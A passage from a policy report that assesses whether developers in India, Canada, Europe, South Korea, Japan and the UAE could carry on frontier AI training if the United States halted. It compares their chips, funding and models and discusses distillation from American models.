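Indian companies probably control only a minority of it. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, claimed in February that his company owned 60 to 70 per cent of India's GPU capacity, according to a CNBC report reposted by Vietnam Star. Yotta's 20,000 chips are equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, so his claim would put the national total at the equivalent of around 80,000 H100s. The two estimates can be reconciled if he left out the chips that American cloud companies run in India. An analysis by Rhodium Group, an American research firm, also suggests that Indian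 companies control only a minority. It attributes roughly 60 per cent of India's data-centre capacity to hyperscalers' leases and less than 13 per cent to centres that only Indian organisations use.

The announced sites are far larger than anything in service. Europe 2031 lists three Indian projects of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. The largest is at Jamnagar in Gujarat and belongs to Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate. Its first 120 megawatts were due in the second half of 2026, according to the market-news site Multibagg AI. At Mistral's ratio of chips to power, that first stage could hold about 38,000 GB300s, enough to complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in four months. Reliance plans to spend $110 billion on AI over seven years, and the Adani group plans to spend $100 billion on 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2035.

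These pledges warrant caution. CFOtech India's *India data centres to deploy 700,000 GPUs in five years* (2026) reports that the investment bank Avendus expects India to have about 5 gigawatts of total data centre capacity by 2030, and counts only about 1 gigawatt of AI capacity among projects under way. ABP Live gives a forecast of up to 10 gigawatts for the same year.

American companies will own some of the new capacity. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have together pledged more than $67.5 billion, including $15 billion from Google for a hub in southern India and $17.5 billion from Microsoft. Reliance and Adani will own their sites, but the market-analysis company Enki AI reports that Reliance wants Meta as a main tenant. If Meta halted company-wide, its share would not automatically become available, so India's government would have to persuade or compel Reliance to give the space to an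 Indian developer.

### What a halt would mean for India

A halt to American frontier training would do little harm to most of what the mission supports, because projects such as Tamil speech recognition or a voice service for farmers do not depend on next year's best model. Sarvam could keep selling all its current products, and Indian teams could keep improving small models with the chips they have or adapt the open weights that Nvidia and Chinese developers have already published.

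The same priorities leave India poorly prepared to take over frontier work. Its subsidies fund many modest projects, and none of its teams has reported a training run anywhere near the size of Grok 4's. If American companies had to stop worldwide, the government could move Sarvam or a new team to Yotta's cluster and hire Indian researchers returning from American laboratories. If the halt applied only within the United States, Google and Microsoft would want their Indian sites for frontier training, and the mission's cloud companies might find customers for their idle chips.

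Supply controls would affect Indian companies first through the models they use, since most business AI work in India runs on foreign clouds. Raghavan called the June order against Anthropic a "wake-up call". Deliveries of new chips would also stop. Krishnan does not expect American restrictions to affect India, which he says Washington sees as a trusted partner. He also points out that the mission uses AMD's chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's. That protects India if one supplier runs short, but all three companies are American and an American ban could cover them all. Tata's new factory in Gujarat will make chips with features of 28 nanometres or larger, several generations behind the process TSMC uses for the H100.

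## Canada: Cohere and the national compute programme

Canada is relying mainly on one company, whereas India supports many small teams. Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models for businesses and governments, announced in October 2026 that it was raising up to C$7 billion ($5.1 billion), more than 20 times what Sarvam AI raised this year. The federal government is one of the investors. That much money could buy the chips for a frontier training run, but Cohere has chosen to build much smaller models. It has also relied heavily on American cloud companies for computing.

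### Small models for large organisations

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former computer science students at the University of Toronto, founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez, the chief executive, co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models.

Cohere sells to organisations that do not want to send their data to another company's servers. Its Command language models can run on a customer's own machines, even ones with no outside network connection. Cohere also sells models that search company documents, transcribe speech and translate. Its North platform runs AI agents that do office work. Its customers include the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada and Fujitsu.

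These customers want a model they can afford to run themselves, so Cohere benefits from keeping its models small. Its flagship, Command A+, came out on 20 May 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active, and it handles 48 languages. According to The Decoder, Cohere says the model runs on just two H100s. That requires storing the weights at low precision. At 4 bits each, they take up about 109 gigabytes, which fits in the two H100s' 160 gigabytes of memory. Cohere published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which VentureBeat describes as a first for the company.

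If Cohere used 30 trillion training tokens, the same guess as for Mistral Large 4, the first training stage took about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the estimate for Mistral's model and less than 1 per cent of the one for Grok 4.

When it came out, Command A+ scored 37 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, about level with Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). On the harder index in use in November, it scored 6, against a median of 23 for large open-weight models (Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*). South Korea's national models, which are a few months newer, did better in December.

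Command A+ does better on a test of whether a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. It answered only 9 per cent of the questions correctly, but it gave a wrong answer to just 14 per cent of the rest, the lowest share of any model at the time. It got about 13 per cent of all questions wrong and declined to answer roughly 78 per cent. Its overall score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was −4. A bank may prefer a model that declines to one that invents an answer, especially if the model can look up the facts in the bank's own files. The result is weak evidence of how close Cohere is to the frontier.

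### Revenue and investors

Investors have raised their valuation of Cohere almost fivefold in two years:

| Date | Occasion | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | $500 million funding round | $5.5 billion |
| August 2025 | Valuation at the time of an agreement with Ottawa | $6.8 billion |
| April 2026 | Planned combination with Aleph Alpha | About $20 billion |
| October 2026 | Round of up to C$7 billion | C$35.7 billion (about $26 billion) |

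The first figure comes from BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, and the second from CP24 (2025). The last figure assumes that Cohere raises the full C$7 billion. Cohere announced only a first closing on 29 October, and by November it had secured most of the money.

The new valuation is slightly higher than Mistral's. Gomez said the round would make Cohere "the largest AI company outside of the United States", which can be true only if he meant by valuation and was excluding China's technology groups.

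Cohere's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) was $240 million at the end of 2025. Cohere (2026) reports that it grew 165 per cent in the year to September. It was presumably no higher in September 2025 than at the end of that year, so it is now at most about $640 million. Investors therefore value Cohere at no less than 40 times its recurring revenue. Cohere also reports that its customers increased twentyfold to 300, which implies only 15 a year earlier, so the count probably leaves out some kinds of customer.

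The German retail group Schwarz leads the round. Other investors include Bell's venture fund, the Montreal firm Inovia Capital, Nvidia, and Prosperity7, which is owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion through a state-owned company, which would give the government about 4.5 per cent of Cohere. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that Ottawa will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, would not disclose the terms but said that "jobs and revenue targets are key". These targets push Cohere to sell more products, and a costly attempt at a frontier model could make the targets harder to meet.

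Cohere says it will use the money partly for computing to train "frontier-level enterprise models". The full C$7 billion would buy about 85,000 GB300 chips at the price in Mistral's March loan. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the extrapolated size of the largest runs of mid-2026, in about nine months. But this would leave Cohere nothing for buildings, staff or its other products, and it has not announced such a plan.

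### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was once Germany's best hope for a frontier developer. It stopped trying to build frontier models and turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI. Its latest public accounts, for 2023, show revenue of less than €1 million.

In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha disclosed their plan to combine, and they signed a final agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The Heidelberg site will focus on research, and Aleph Alpha's joint chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer. Schwarz, already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, is investing €500 million, according to *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* (Marchandon).

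The news agency dpa calls the merger effectively a takeover in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, which fits the difference in the companies' size and the choice of name. The merger had not closed by November, when BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) described it as in the final stages.

Aleph Alpha adds little to Cohere's ability to train large models, although in October it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry. It mainly contributes German public customers, researchers and its connection with Schwarz.

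The German government will also become a shareholder, for a symbolic €1. In return it gets special rights, including commitments from Cohere to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany, according to NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Der Spiegel reported in November that the digital minister was exploring a much larger stake. The money could come from a secret €4 billion item in the 2027 budget, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*. Unlike G42, which Washington wants to become American, Cohere has two governments paying to keep it Canadian and German. These arrangements give it political protection that Mistral gets only informally.

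### Whose computers Cohere uses

Cohere has mostly trained its models on computers that belong to American companies. It signed a long-term agreement for Google's TPUs in 2021, and in 2023 it agreed to train and run its models on Oracle's cloud. It later rented Nvidia chips from CoreWeave, which specialises in AI computing. Cohere does not publish how many chips it uses or how much of its training takes place in each country.

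To bring some of this work to Canada, the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million in December 2024, as part of a C$725 million project, for computing in a new Canadian data centre. The funding was meant to attract a private company to build the site. The federal record of the agreement, in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, describes Cohere as the project's anchor customer. Part of the money is for people who label training data.

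Canada's public computing programme supports a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, that CoreWeave, an American company, runs on Nvidia chips. The government expected it to open in 2025. If the whole C$725 million had gone on H100s, it would have bought about 17,000, half the number needed for a one-year training run of Grok 4's estimated size.

Cohere has promised to invest C$1.7 billion ($1.2 billion) in Canadian computing by 2030. Its chief AI officer, Joëlle Pineau, who used to lead Meta's AI research group, told BetaKit that the money covers Cohere's own data centres and partnerships with other companies. At Mistral's price per chip, the sum would buy about 20,000 GB300s, enough to complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in under ten months. By 2030 a run of that size will almost certainly be far below the frontier, unless a halt has stopped the frontier from advancing.

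Germany may be a more important source of computing for Cohere. Schwarz will supply it through its cloud company, StackIT, and is spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German campus for up to 100,000 AI chips. If these were GB300s, a quarter of them could complete the same run in less than eight months. Cohere would have to compete for the chips with StackIT's other customers, and Schwarz has also promised to support Europe's joint laboratory.

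### Ottawa's compute strategy

The C$240 million for Cohere was the first award under the C$2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. Ottawa presented the strategy in December 2024 and divided the money three ways. Up to C$700 million would help companies and universities build data centres, and Cohere's award came from this part. Up to C$1 billion would pay for public machines, including C$705 million for a new supercomputer. The remaining C$300 million went to the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies rent computing time.

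The access fund supports small projects, paying up to C$5 million for each, which would buy fewer than 120 H100s outright. It initially covered up to two-thirds of the cost of using Canadian clouds and half for foreign ones, so some of the money meant to make Canada more independent could be spent on American clouds.

The new supercomputer is still only planned. At the price Mistral paid for GB300 chips, the whole C$705 million would buy about 8,500 of them, which would take 22 months to complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size. Universities would also expect to share the machine. The federal budget of November 2025 announced C$925.6 million over five years for large-scale public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so announcements of public compute in Canada overlap, as they do in the EU.

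Ottawa's promised stake in Cohere could equal more than a third of its earlier investment in AI and digital research infrastructure. The Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024) put that investment at C$4.4 billion since 2016.

The largest Canadian sites have only been announced. Europe 2031 lists two, of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts, and warns that projects this large may be less likely to go ahead outside the United States and Europe. At Mistral's ratio of chips to power, the two together could hold about 1.1 million GB300s. Neither the access fund nor the planned supercomputer would give a Canadian developer any right to use these sites.

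### The research institutes and LawZero

Canada's reputation in AI comes mainly from its universities. In 2017 it became the first country with a national AI strategy, which supported three research institutes. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton helped start the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Richard Sutton is based at Amii in Edmonton. The institutes train researchers and help companies use AI, but none builds frontier models. Their dedicated public clusters have around 2,000 chips in total, most slower than an H100.

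Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025. He thinks the most dangerous AI systems would be agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, and he wants to build Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own. One part would propose explanations for observations, and another would use those explanations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Scientist AI could also guard an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

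Critics doubt that the separation would last. Anyone who repeatedly asked a capable enough predictor which action was most likely to succeed, and then carried out its answers, would have built something close to an agent. Bengio accepts that people could misuse the system this way, so the safety of the approach depends partly on who controls it.

LawZero does not train at frontier scale. It started with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, which would buy 500 GB300 chips at the price Mistral paid. Even with ten times as many chips, a training run of Grok 4's estimated size would take more than three years. LawZero can test its methods on small models or train existing open models further. If a halt banned training above a fixed number of FLOP, it would need an exemption to train a version of Scientist AI above that limit.

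### How a halt would affect Cohere

Cohere's present models are small enough to fall below the compute thresholds of some proposed halts. If the Sanders and Casar bill applied from 10^25 operations, Cohere could probably train a model the size of Command A+ even in an American data centre. The MIRI team's draft treaty would prohibit that training run because it bans training from 10^24 FLOP. The three kinds of halt would matter to Cohere mainly if it decided to build a model about a hundred times larger.

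If the United States stopped frontier training only on its own territory, Cohere could do its larger runs in Canada or Germany, but its San Francisco staff might not be allowed to work on them. American laboratories would compete with Cohere for data centres in Canada, as they would in Europe. Canada would attract them more than most countries because it borders the United States, has plenty of clean electricity and needs no American licence to import chips.

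A halt that also covered American companies abroad would give Cohere its best chance. It could hire Canadians who had worked on frontier models in California, and they could return without a visa. Oracle and CoreWeave might still be allowed to rent it chips, but a strict law could forbid American companies to host anyone's frontier training. Cohere would then depend on StackIT and on whatever it had built itself. It would probably need two or three years to reach a training run the size of Grok 4's, because its staff would have to learn to run much larger clusters. Its customers might not want to pay for that, since a bank satisfied with a model that runs on two H100s would gain little from one that needs a hundred.

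Supply controls would do the most damage, because Cohere could lose its rented American chips within hours. Copies of Command that customers had already installed would keep working, which is an advantage of Cohere's business. Further training would have to use chips that Schwarz or Canadian companies already held.

Canada has long had easier access to American technology than most allies, but the June order against Anthropic's models covered Canadians too. Like Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act, Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act of 1985 lets the government forbid companies in the country to obey certain foreign laws. Ottawa has used it against the American embargo on Cuba. It could order CoreWeave's Canadian business to keep serving Cohere, though CoreWeave, like Google in Britain, could presumably shut down much of its site remotely. Canada also sells most of its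 exports to the United States, so such an order would be a much larger risk than Cohere's current models could justify.

The Canadian government might prefer to join the halt. Bengio and Hinton, the country's two most famous AI scientists, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

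## Who could carry on under each kind of US halt

Most developers outside the United States and China, including Cohere, could legally keep training if American companies stopped, but few have enough chips to build a frontier model. Google DeepMind's London staff have recent experience building one, but their American owner would have to stop in two of the three kinds of halt.

### The developers side by side

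The scores in the table come from version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. In late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Google's best model scored between them. The times are for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's. They assume 16-bit numbers, 40 per cent of peak speed and no other users, so some are longer than earlier figures that assumed half of peak speed.

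| Developer | Best model and score | Chips under its control | Time for the run | Largest source of money | Owners | What Washington could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London | Gemini 4, between 47 and 65 | None of its own; Google may have 250,000 H100-equivalents outside the US (guess) | 2 months (guess) | Alphabet | American | Everything, through Google |
| Mistral | Large 4, below 32 (inferred) | 3,800 in use; loan for 13,800 | 4 years; 14 months with all 13,800 | €3 billion round | French founders; European, Asian and American investors | New Nvidia chips |
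| Europe's joint laboratory | None | About 11,400 H100-equivalents, under consideration | 3.5 years | Private partners, €800 million promised | Seven European governments | Chips for new public sites, AMD's help |
| G42 and MBZUAI | K2 Think V2, no comparable score | Licence for up to 35,000; number installed unknown | 5.5 months with all 35,000 | Abu Dhabi's state funds | Emirati; G42 may become American | New chips, through G42's expiring exemption |
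| South Korea's three teams | Upstage's Solar Pro 4, 14 | About 1,000 public chips per team | 18 years | Parent companies and the state | South Korean | 10,000 Rubin chips planned for 2027 |
| Noetra and SoftBank Corp. | Sarashina, no comparable score | About 13,800 H100-equivalents at SoftBank in 2025 | 2.9 years | Japanese state, up to 1 trillion yen | Japanese | 27,500 Rubin chips planned for 2028 |
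| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 105B, no comparable score | 4,086 H100s, subsidised for six months | 10 years | $234 million round | Mostly Indian | New chips |
| Cohere | Command A+, 6 | Undisclosed, mostly rented | No basis for an estimate | Round of up to C$7 billion | Canadian founders; German and other investors | Rented American chips |

Most of the largest clusters in the table are licensed, financed or planned. The table leaves out London's Ineffable Intelligence because the company has published neither a model nor a chip count.

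### The argument that nobody could take over

The case against all of these developers rests on four claims: they are behind, they have few chips and those are American, they are short of money, and their progress draws on American models. If all four are true, an American halt would leave nobody outside China able to lead.

The evidence that they are behind is strong. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and every model to lead it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The best models from France, South Korea and Canada score below the best Chinese ones, so they are probably further behind, perhaps by a year or more. DeepMind's staff are an exception, because they help build one of the leading models.

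Europe and South Korea are also clearly short of AI chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found in June that Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. They knew of no large operating concentration of AI chips in South Korea.

Chinese chips could not easily fill the gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of Huawei's largest AI sites has about 7 per cent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2. That would be around 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in about eight months. A developer outside China would have to persuade Huawei to give up much of this site, which Chinese companies also need.

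The premise about money is the weakest. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. A developer that spent $1 billion this year would have to spend between $8 billion and $43 billion three years from now, and few governments would pay that. But matching a level that has stopped rising does not require growing budgets, and Mistral, Cohere, Japan and Abu Dhabi can all raise $1 billion. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent but has shown no "meaningful interest in competing seriously". Europe's modestly funded joint laboratory fits that description.

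### How much progress comes from American models

If other countries' developers depend on American models, an American halt would slow them too. mtslive's *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues from this that the United States might not need a treaty. It claims that Chinese companies can race to keep up with public American models but cannot take the lead when those models stop improving. The essay calls its case "all speculation". It also proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's capability derives from American models, which would be useful but which nobody has done.

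The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has come closest to such a measurement for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the method. IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses DeepSeek's published experiments and other evidence to estimate that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag Epoch AI measures.

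The 13-month estimate is consistent with other growth rates. Training compute for the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the FLOP needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. Together these are equivalent to a 12- to 15-fold increase in compute each year, so a 16-fold advantage equals 12 to 13 months. The estimate for distillation is much less certain, because ChinaTalk itself describes the evidence behind it as scarce.

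Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But Khan also co-wrote the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and evasion of its chip controls. But Anthropic wants Congress to act against distillation, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

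Distillation helps because it reduces the need for the most compute-intensive experiments. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the answers this work produces without repeating all of it. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent with 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. But DeepSeek could see that model's full reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

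Several observers think people exaggerate how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that text from a stronger model helps a new model learn to reason quickly, but does not think Chinese progress would slow much without it. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation improves models only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined how three Chinese companies had used Claude and found the likely benefit "very mixed". Much ordinary distillation only uses a strong model to clean up existing data, which several models can do.

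These objections rule out the strongest version of *America First*, in which Chinese companies only copy. They are compatible with IFP's estimate, since a company could gain six months from American models and still do excellent research. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates home-grown capability, which comes from a country's own chips, people and data, from capability that derives from the United States. The second kind also includes gains from smuggled chips, stolen secrets and the use of American models as research assistants. ChinaTalk adds that followers can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the price a few months after the leaders do. All of these sources would gradually run out in a long halt.

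ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a partial test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models in July 2026, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly argued that distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them. He also acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind. The Information reported instead that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

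A larger test has begun. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from three to six. At about the time the defences were introduced, Washington restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, has reportedly delayed models for lack of chips. If Chinese companies fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the defences and how much from the shortage of chips.

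Almost all of this evidence concerns China. Mistral or LG would probably find it harder to get away with large-scale distillation from Claude or ChatGPT, because American companies forbid it and could sue them more easily than Chinese developers. Both can still benefit indirectly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that gains from distillation by one Chinese developer spread to others. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how these gains could reach Western companies too, since Chinese developers allegedly learn from American models and publish weights that Western developers can lawfully use. Sakana AI's Namazu is built on a Chinese model, so it may have benefited from American models that Sakana never distilled.

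The dependence matters most for going beyond the American level. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to keep up: find better algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or train on their models. The last two work only up to the rivals' level. The first can take a laboratory further, but researchers with more chips have an advantage there too, because they can run more experiments. During a halt, the developer with the most chips among those still working, most likely a Chinese company, would have that advantage.

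### What changes when the frontier stops

The argument that nobody could take over mostly describes a race against leaders who keep moving. If they stopped, a follower could close the gap at its own speed. The growth rates used to check IFP's estimate give a rough time:

Years needed = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A developer's effective compute grows as it adds chips and as better algorithms get more from each one. Mistral's gap here is OpenAI's total chip stock at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, divided by Mistral's.

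| Mistral starts with | Gap | If its chips also grow four- to fivefold a year | If it gets no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,800 chips | 49-fold | 17 to 19 months | 3.5 years |
| 3,800 chips | 177-fold | 23 to 25 months | 4.7 years |

These are guesses with wide margins of error. OpenAI has more chips now, which would lengthen all the times. Algorithms might also improve more slowly once American researchers stopped publishing and sharing ideas. Distillation and open weights would shorten the times, and Mistral could also risk all its chips on a single training run. With its 13,800 chips and no additions, it could reach the extrapolated size of the largest runs of mid-2026 in about two and a half years, but it would have little capacity left for experiments or customers. The growth assumption is at least consistent with Mistral's plans, since 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 would give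 it more than four times 13,800 chips.

Open weights would save more time, because a European or Korean team could download a model and spend its own compute only on improving it. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap may be wider in some skills. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on a test of 41 security flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. American companies also test some models for months before releasing them, and nobody abroad can download or distil those models during that time. A follower would therefore match the last public American model before it reached the level at which American laboratories had stopped.

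If the United States halted, some of the money and chips left idle there might move abroad. Money could move most easily. One per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 would roughly equal everything Mistral has raised since 2024. But the same investors would be losing money on American AI companies, and emergency powers could block some transfers. Chips already in the United States would need export licences. Asia, however, has had a surplus of computing capacity since Washington restricted rentals to Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Japanese or Korean developers could perhaps rent it immediately.

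Researchers could move more easily than chips, although many might not want to. In July 2026, according to Fist and colleagues, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. Some of the most capable people would presumably support a halt and refuse to help a foreign company get around it.

Governments might also spend more on AI developers after losing access to American models. The June order, which cut off access for 18 days, is the only real test so far. Canada then promised Cohere up to C$1.6 billion and Germany showed interest in a larger stake, but Europe's joint laboratory and Japan's national company were already in preparation. A permanent cut-off would frighten governments more. But extra money would help little during a halt with supply controls, because Nvidia could not sell chips to the developers.

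### If the United States halted only on its own soil

A territorial halt would slow American companies at first, because nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but it would not stop them. Google could keep developing Gemini in London and train it on chips outside the United States. OpenAI could move training runs to Abu Dhabi if its partners agreed to give up capacity promised to customers. These companies already have the methods, data and staff to go beyond the current frontier, so they would be the most likely to lead outside China.

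Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy used a financial model to calculate that a one-year delay in American projects would drop the United States to fifth place as a location for data centres, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A ban on frontier training is different from a delay in opening data centres, but it would push investors to look for new sites in the same countries.

Under a territorial halt, Mistral, Cohere, Sarvam and the Japanese and Korean companies would continue, but they would have to compete with American companies abroad for chips, power and researchers. The halt would help them reach the level American companies had reached before it, but would do little to help them lead. Their best chance would come if the president used export controls to keep American companies' chips and model weights in the United States, as Redwood Research thinks he could, because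 a territorial halt would then resemble a company-wide one.

### If American companies had to stop everywhere

A company-wide halt would stop Google DeepMind, along with OpenAI's and Microsoft's frontier training abroad. It would also stop G42 if G42 had become American by then. Everyone else could continue and keep buying chips.

Mistral would be the most likely of the others to match the American level first. It already trains large models from scratch, controls its own cluster, and could hire people from DeepMind, a short train journey away. If the halt began in early 2027, Mistral would reach the American level between mid-2028 and early 2029 by the estimates above, assuming it used its new chips for research instead of renting most of them to customers.

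Several others could follow at about the same time or a little later. South Korea could attempt a training run the size of Grok 4's in 2028 if its project received the planned Rubin chips. Noetra's cluster is due in June 2028, and its staff would then have to learn to use it. Cohere has the money but would need to change its business. G42 could be faster than any of them if it stayed Emirati, received all its chips and hired an experienced team, but its record gives little reason to expect that. Sarvam and Europe's joint laboratory would probably take longest, though either could be useful to a better-equipped partner.

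Going beyond the American level would be much harder, and Chinese companies would probably do it first because they start closer to the frontier and have more chips. If China had also stopped, Mistral or a new company with many former DeepMind researchers could well take the lead by around 2030, though progress would probably be slower than it is today. An unexpected method could change this, and Ineffable Intelligence's plan to build AI that learns from experience is one of the few candidates outside the large companies.

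### If Washington also withheld chips and models

Supply controls would stop South Korea's frontier project, Noetra and Europe's gigafactories early on, because they all depend on American chips that have not arrived. Within hours, Cohere could lose the chips it rents from American companies. Google DeepMind would stop for the same reason as in a company-wide halt.

Mistral, SoftBank Corp. and the operators of Europe's public supercomputers could keep running the machines they have. Mistral might still match the level at which the United States stopped, probably after three to five years if it trained from scratch. It could do so sooner if it started from a good Chinese model. European governments could help it get there faster by lending it the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany. South Korea could gather its 13,000 public chips in one place. Nobody in this group would be likely to pass that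 level. Better algorithms can get more out of a fixed set of chips for a few years, but the chips would eventually wear out and Chinese companies would have many more.

Much would depend on how completely Washington enforced the controls. Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* expects them to lose much of that compute if the Commerce Department enforces November's rule, but is unsure that it will. A week after issuing the rule, the government was already suspected of going easy on Nvidia, because President Trump had pressed the company's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had stepped down over a chip-diversion scandal. European and Asian buyers would try to exploit similarly weak enforcement. Their governments would also have more influence in Washington than China has, and could ask for exemptions.

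### Should middle powers try?

The advanced economies outside the United States and China, often called middle powers, disagree about whether to build frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states cannot train models at the leaders' pace. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models as a reserve, pooled regional projects and long-term investment in talent. Their conclusion depends on the leaders keeping their pace. A company-wide halt would put training within reach of a few more countries, while guarantees of access to American models would lose value as the models aged. Their warning that the open-weight reserve is vulnerable to political decisions would become more serious, because the best open models come from China and Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing.

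Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, is more sceptical. According to Schwab and colleagues, he regards the impulse towards AI sovereignty as a badly calibrated reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they cannot realistically constrain American developers through domestic law or treaties, and should concentrate on governing how AI is used. He also argues that a country without a frontier developer suffers the disruption from AI but receives few of the gains. That last point could support building a developer, but only if the attempt had a reasonable chance of success, and most of these countries have little chance today. A long company-wide halt would improve the odds for France, and perhaps for South Korea, Japan and Canada, but it would also slow the disruption that makes the attempt seem urgent.

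Others want countries to pool their resources. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and propose a coalition that combines land, electricity, capital and supply chains. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together in a public-private partnership, starting with a pilot project and eventually absorbing separate projects. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies, and that access to advanced chips would persuade countries to join.

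Both plans depend on the United States, the country that would have halted. Without it, a coalition could draw on Mistral's 13,800 chips, Jupiter, South Korea's 13,000 public chips, SoftBank's machines, Japan's ABCI and Britain's Isambard-AI. Together these add up to about 114,000 H100-equivalents, a fifteenth of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. In a single cluster, they could complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in a little over four months, but they are spread across five countries, and training one model over such distances is slow and difficult. Pooling existing chips would therefore help mainly with experiments and serving users. Pooling money for one new site would be more useful, if Washington still allowed chip sales.

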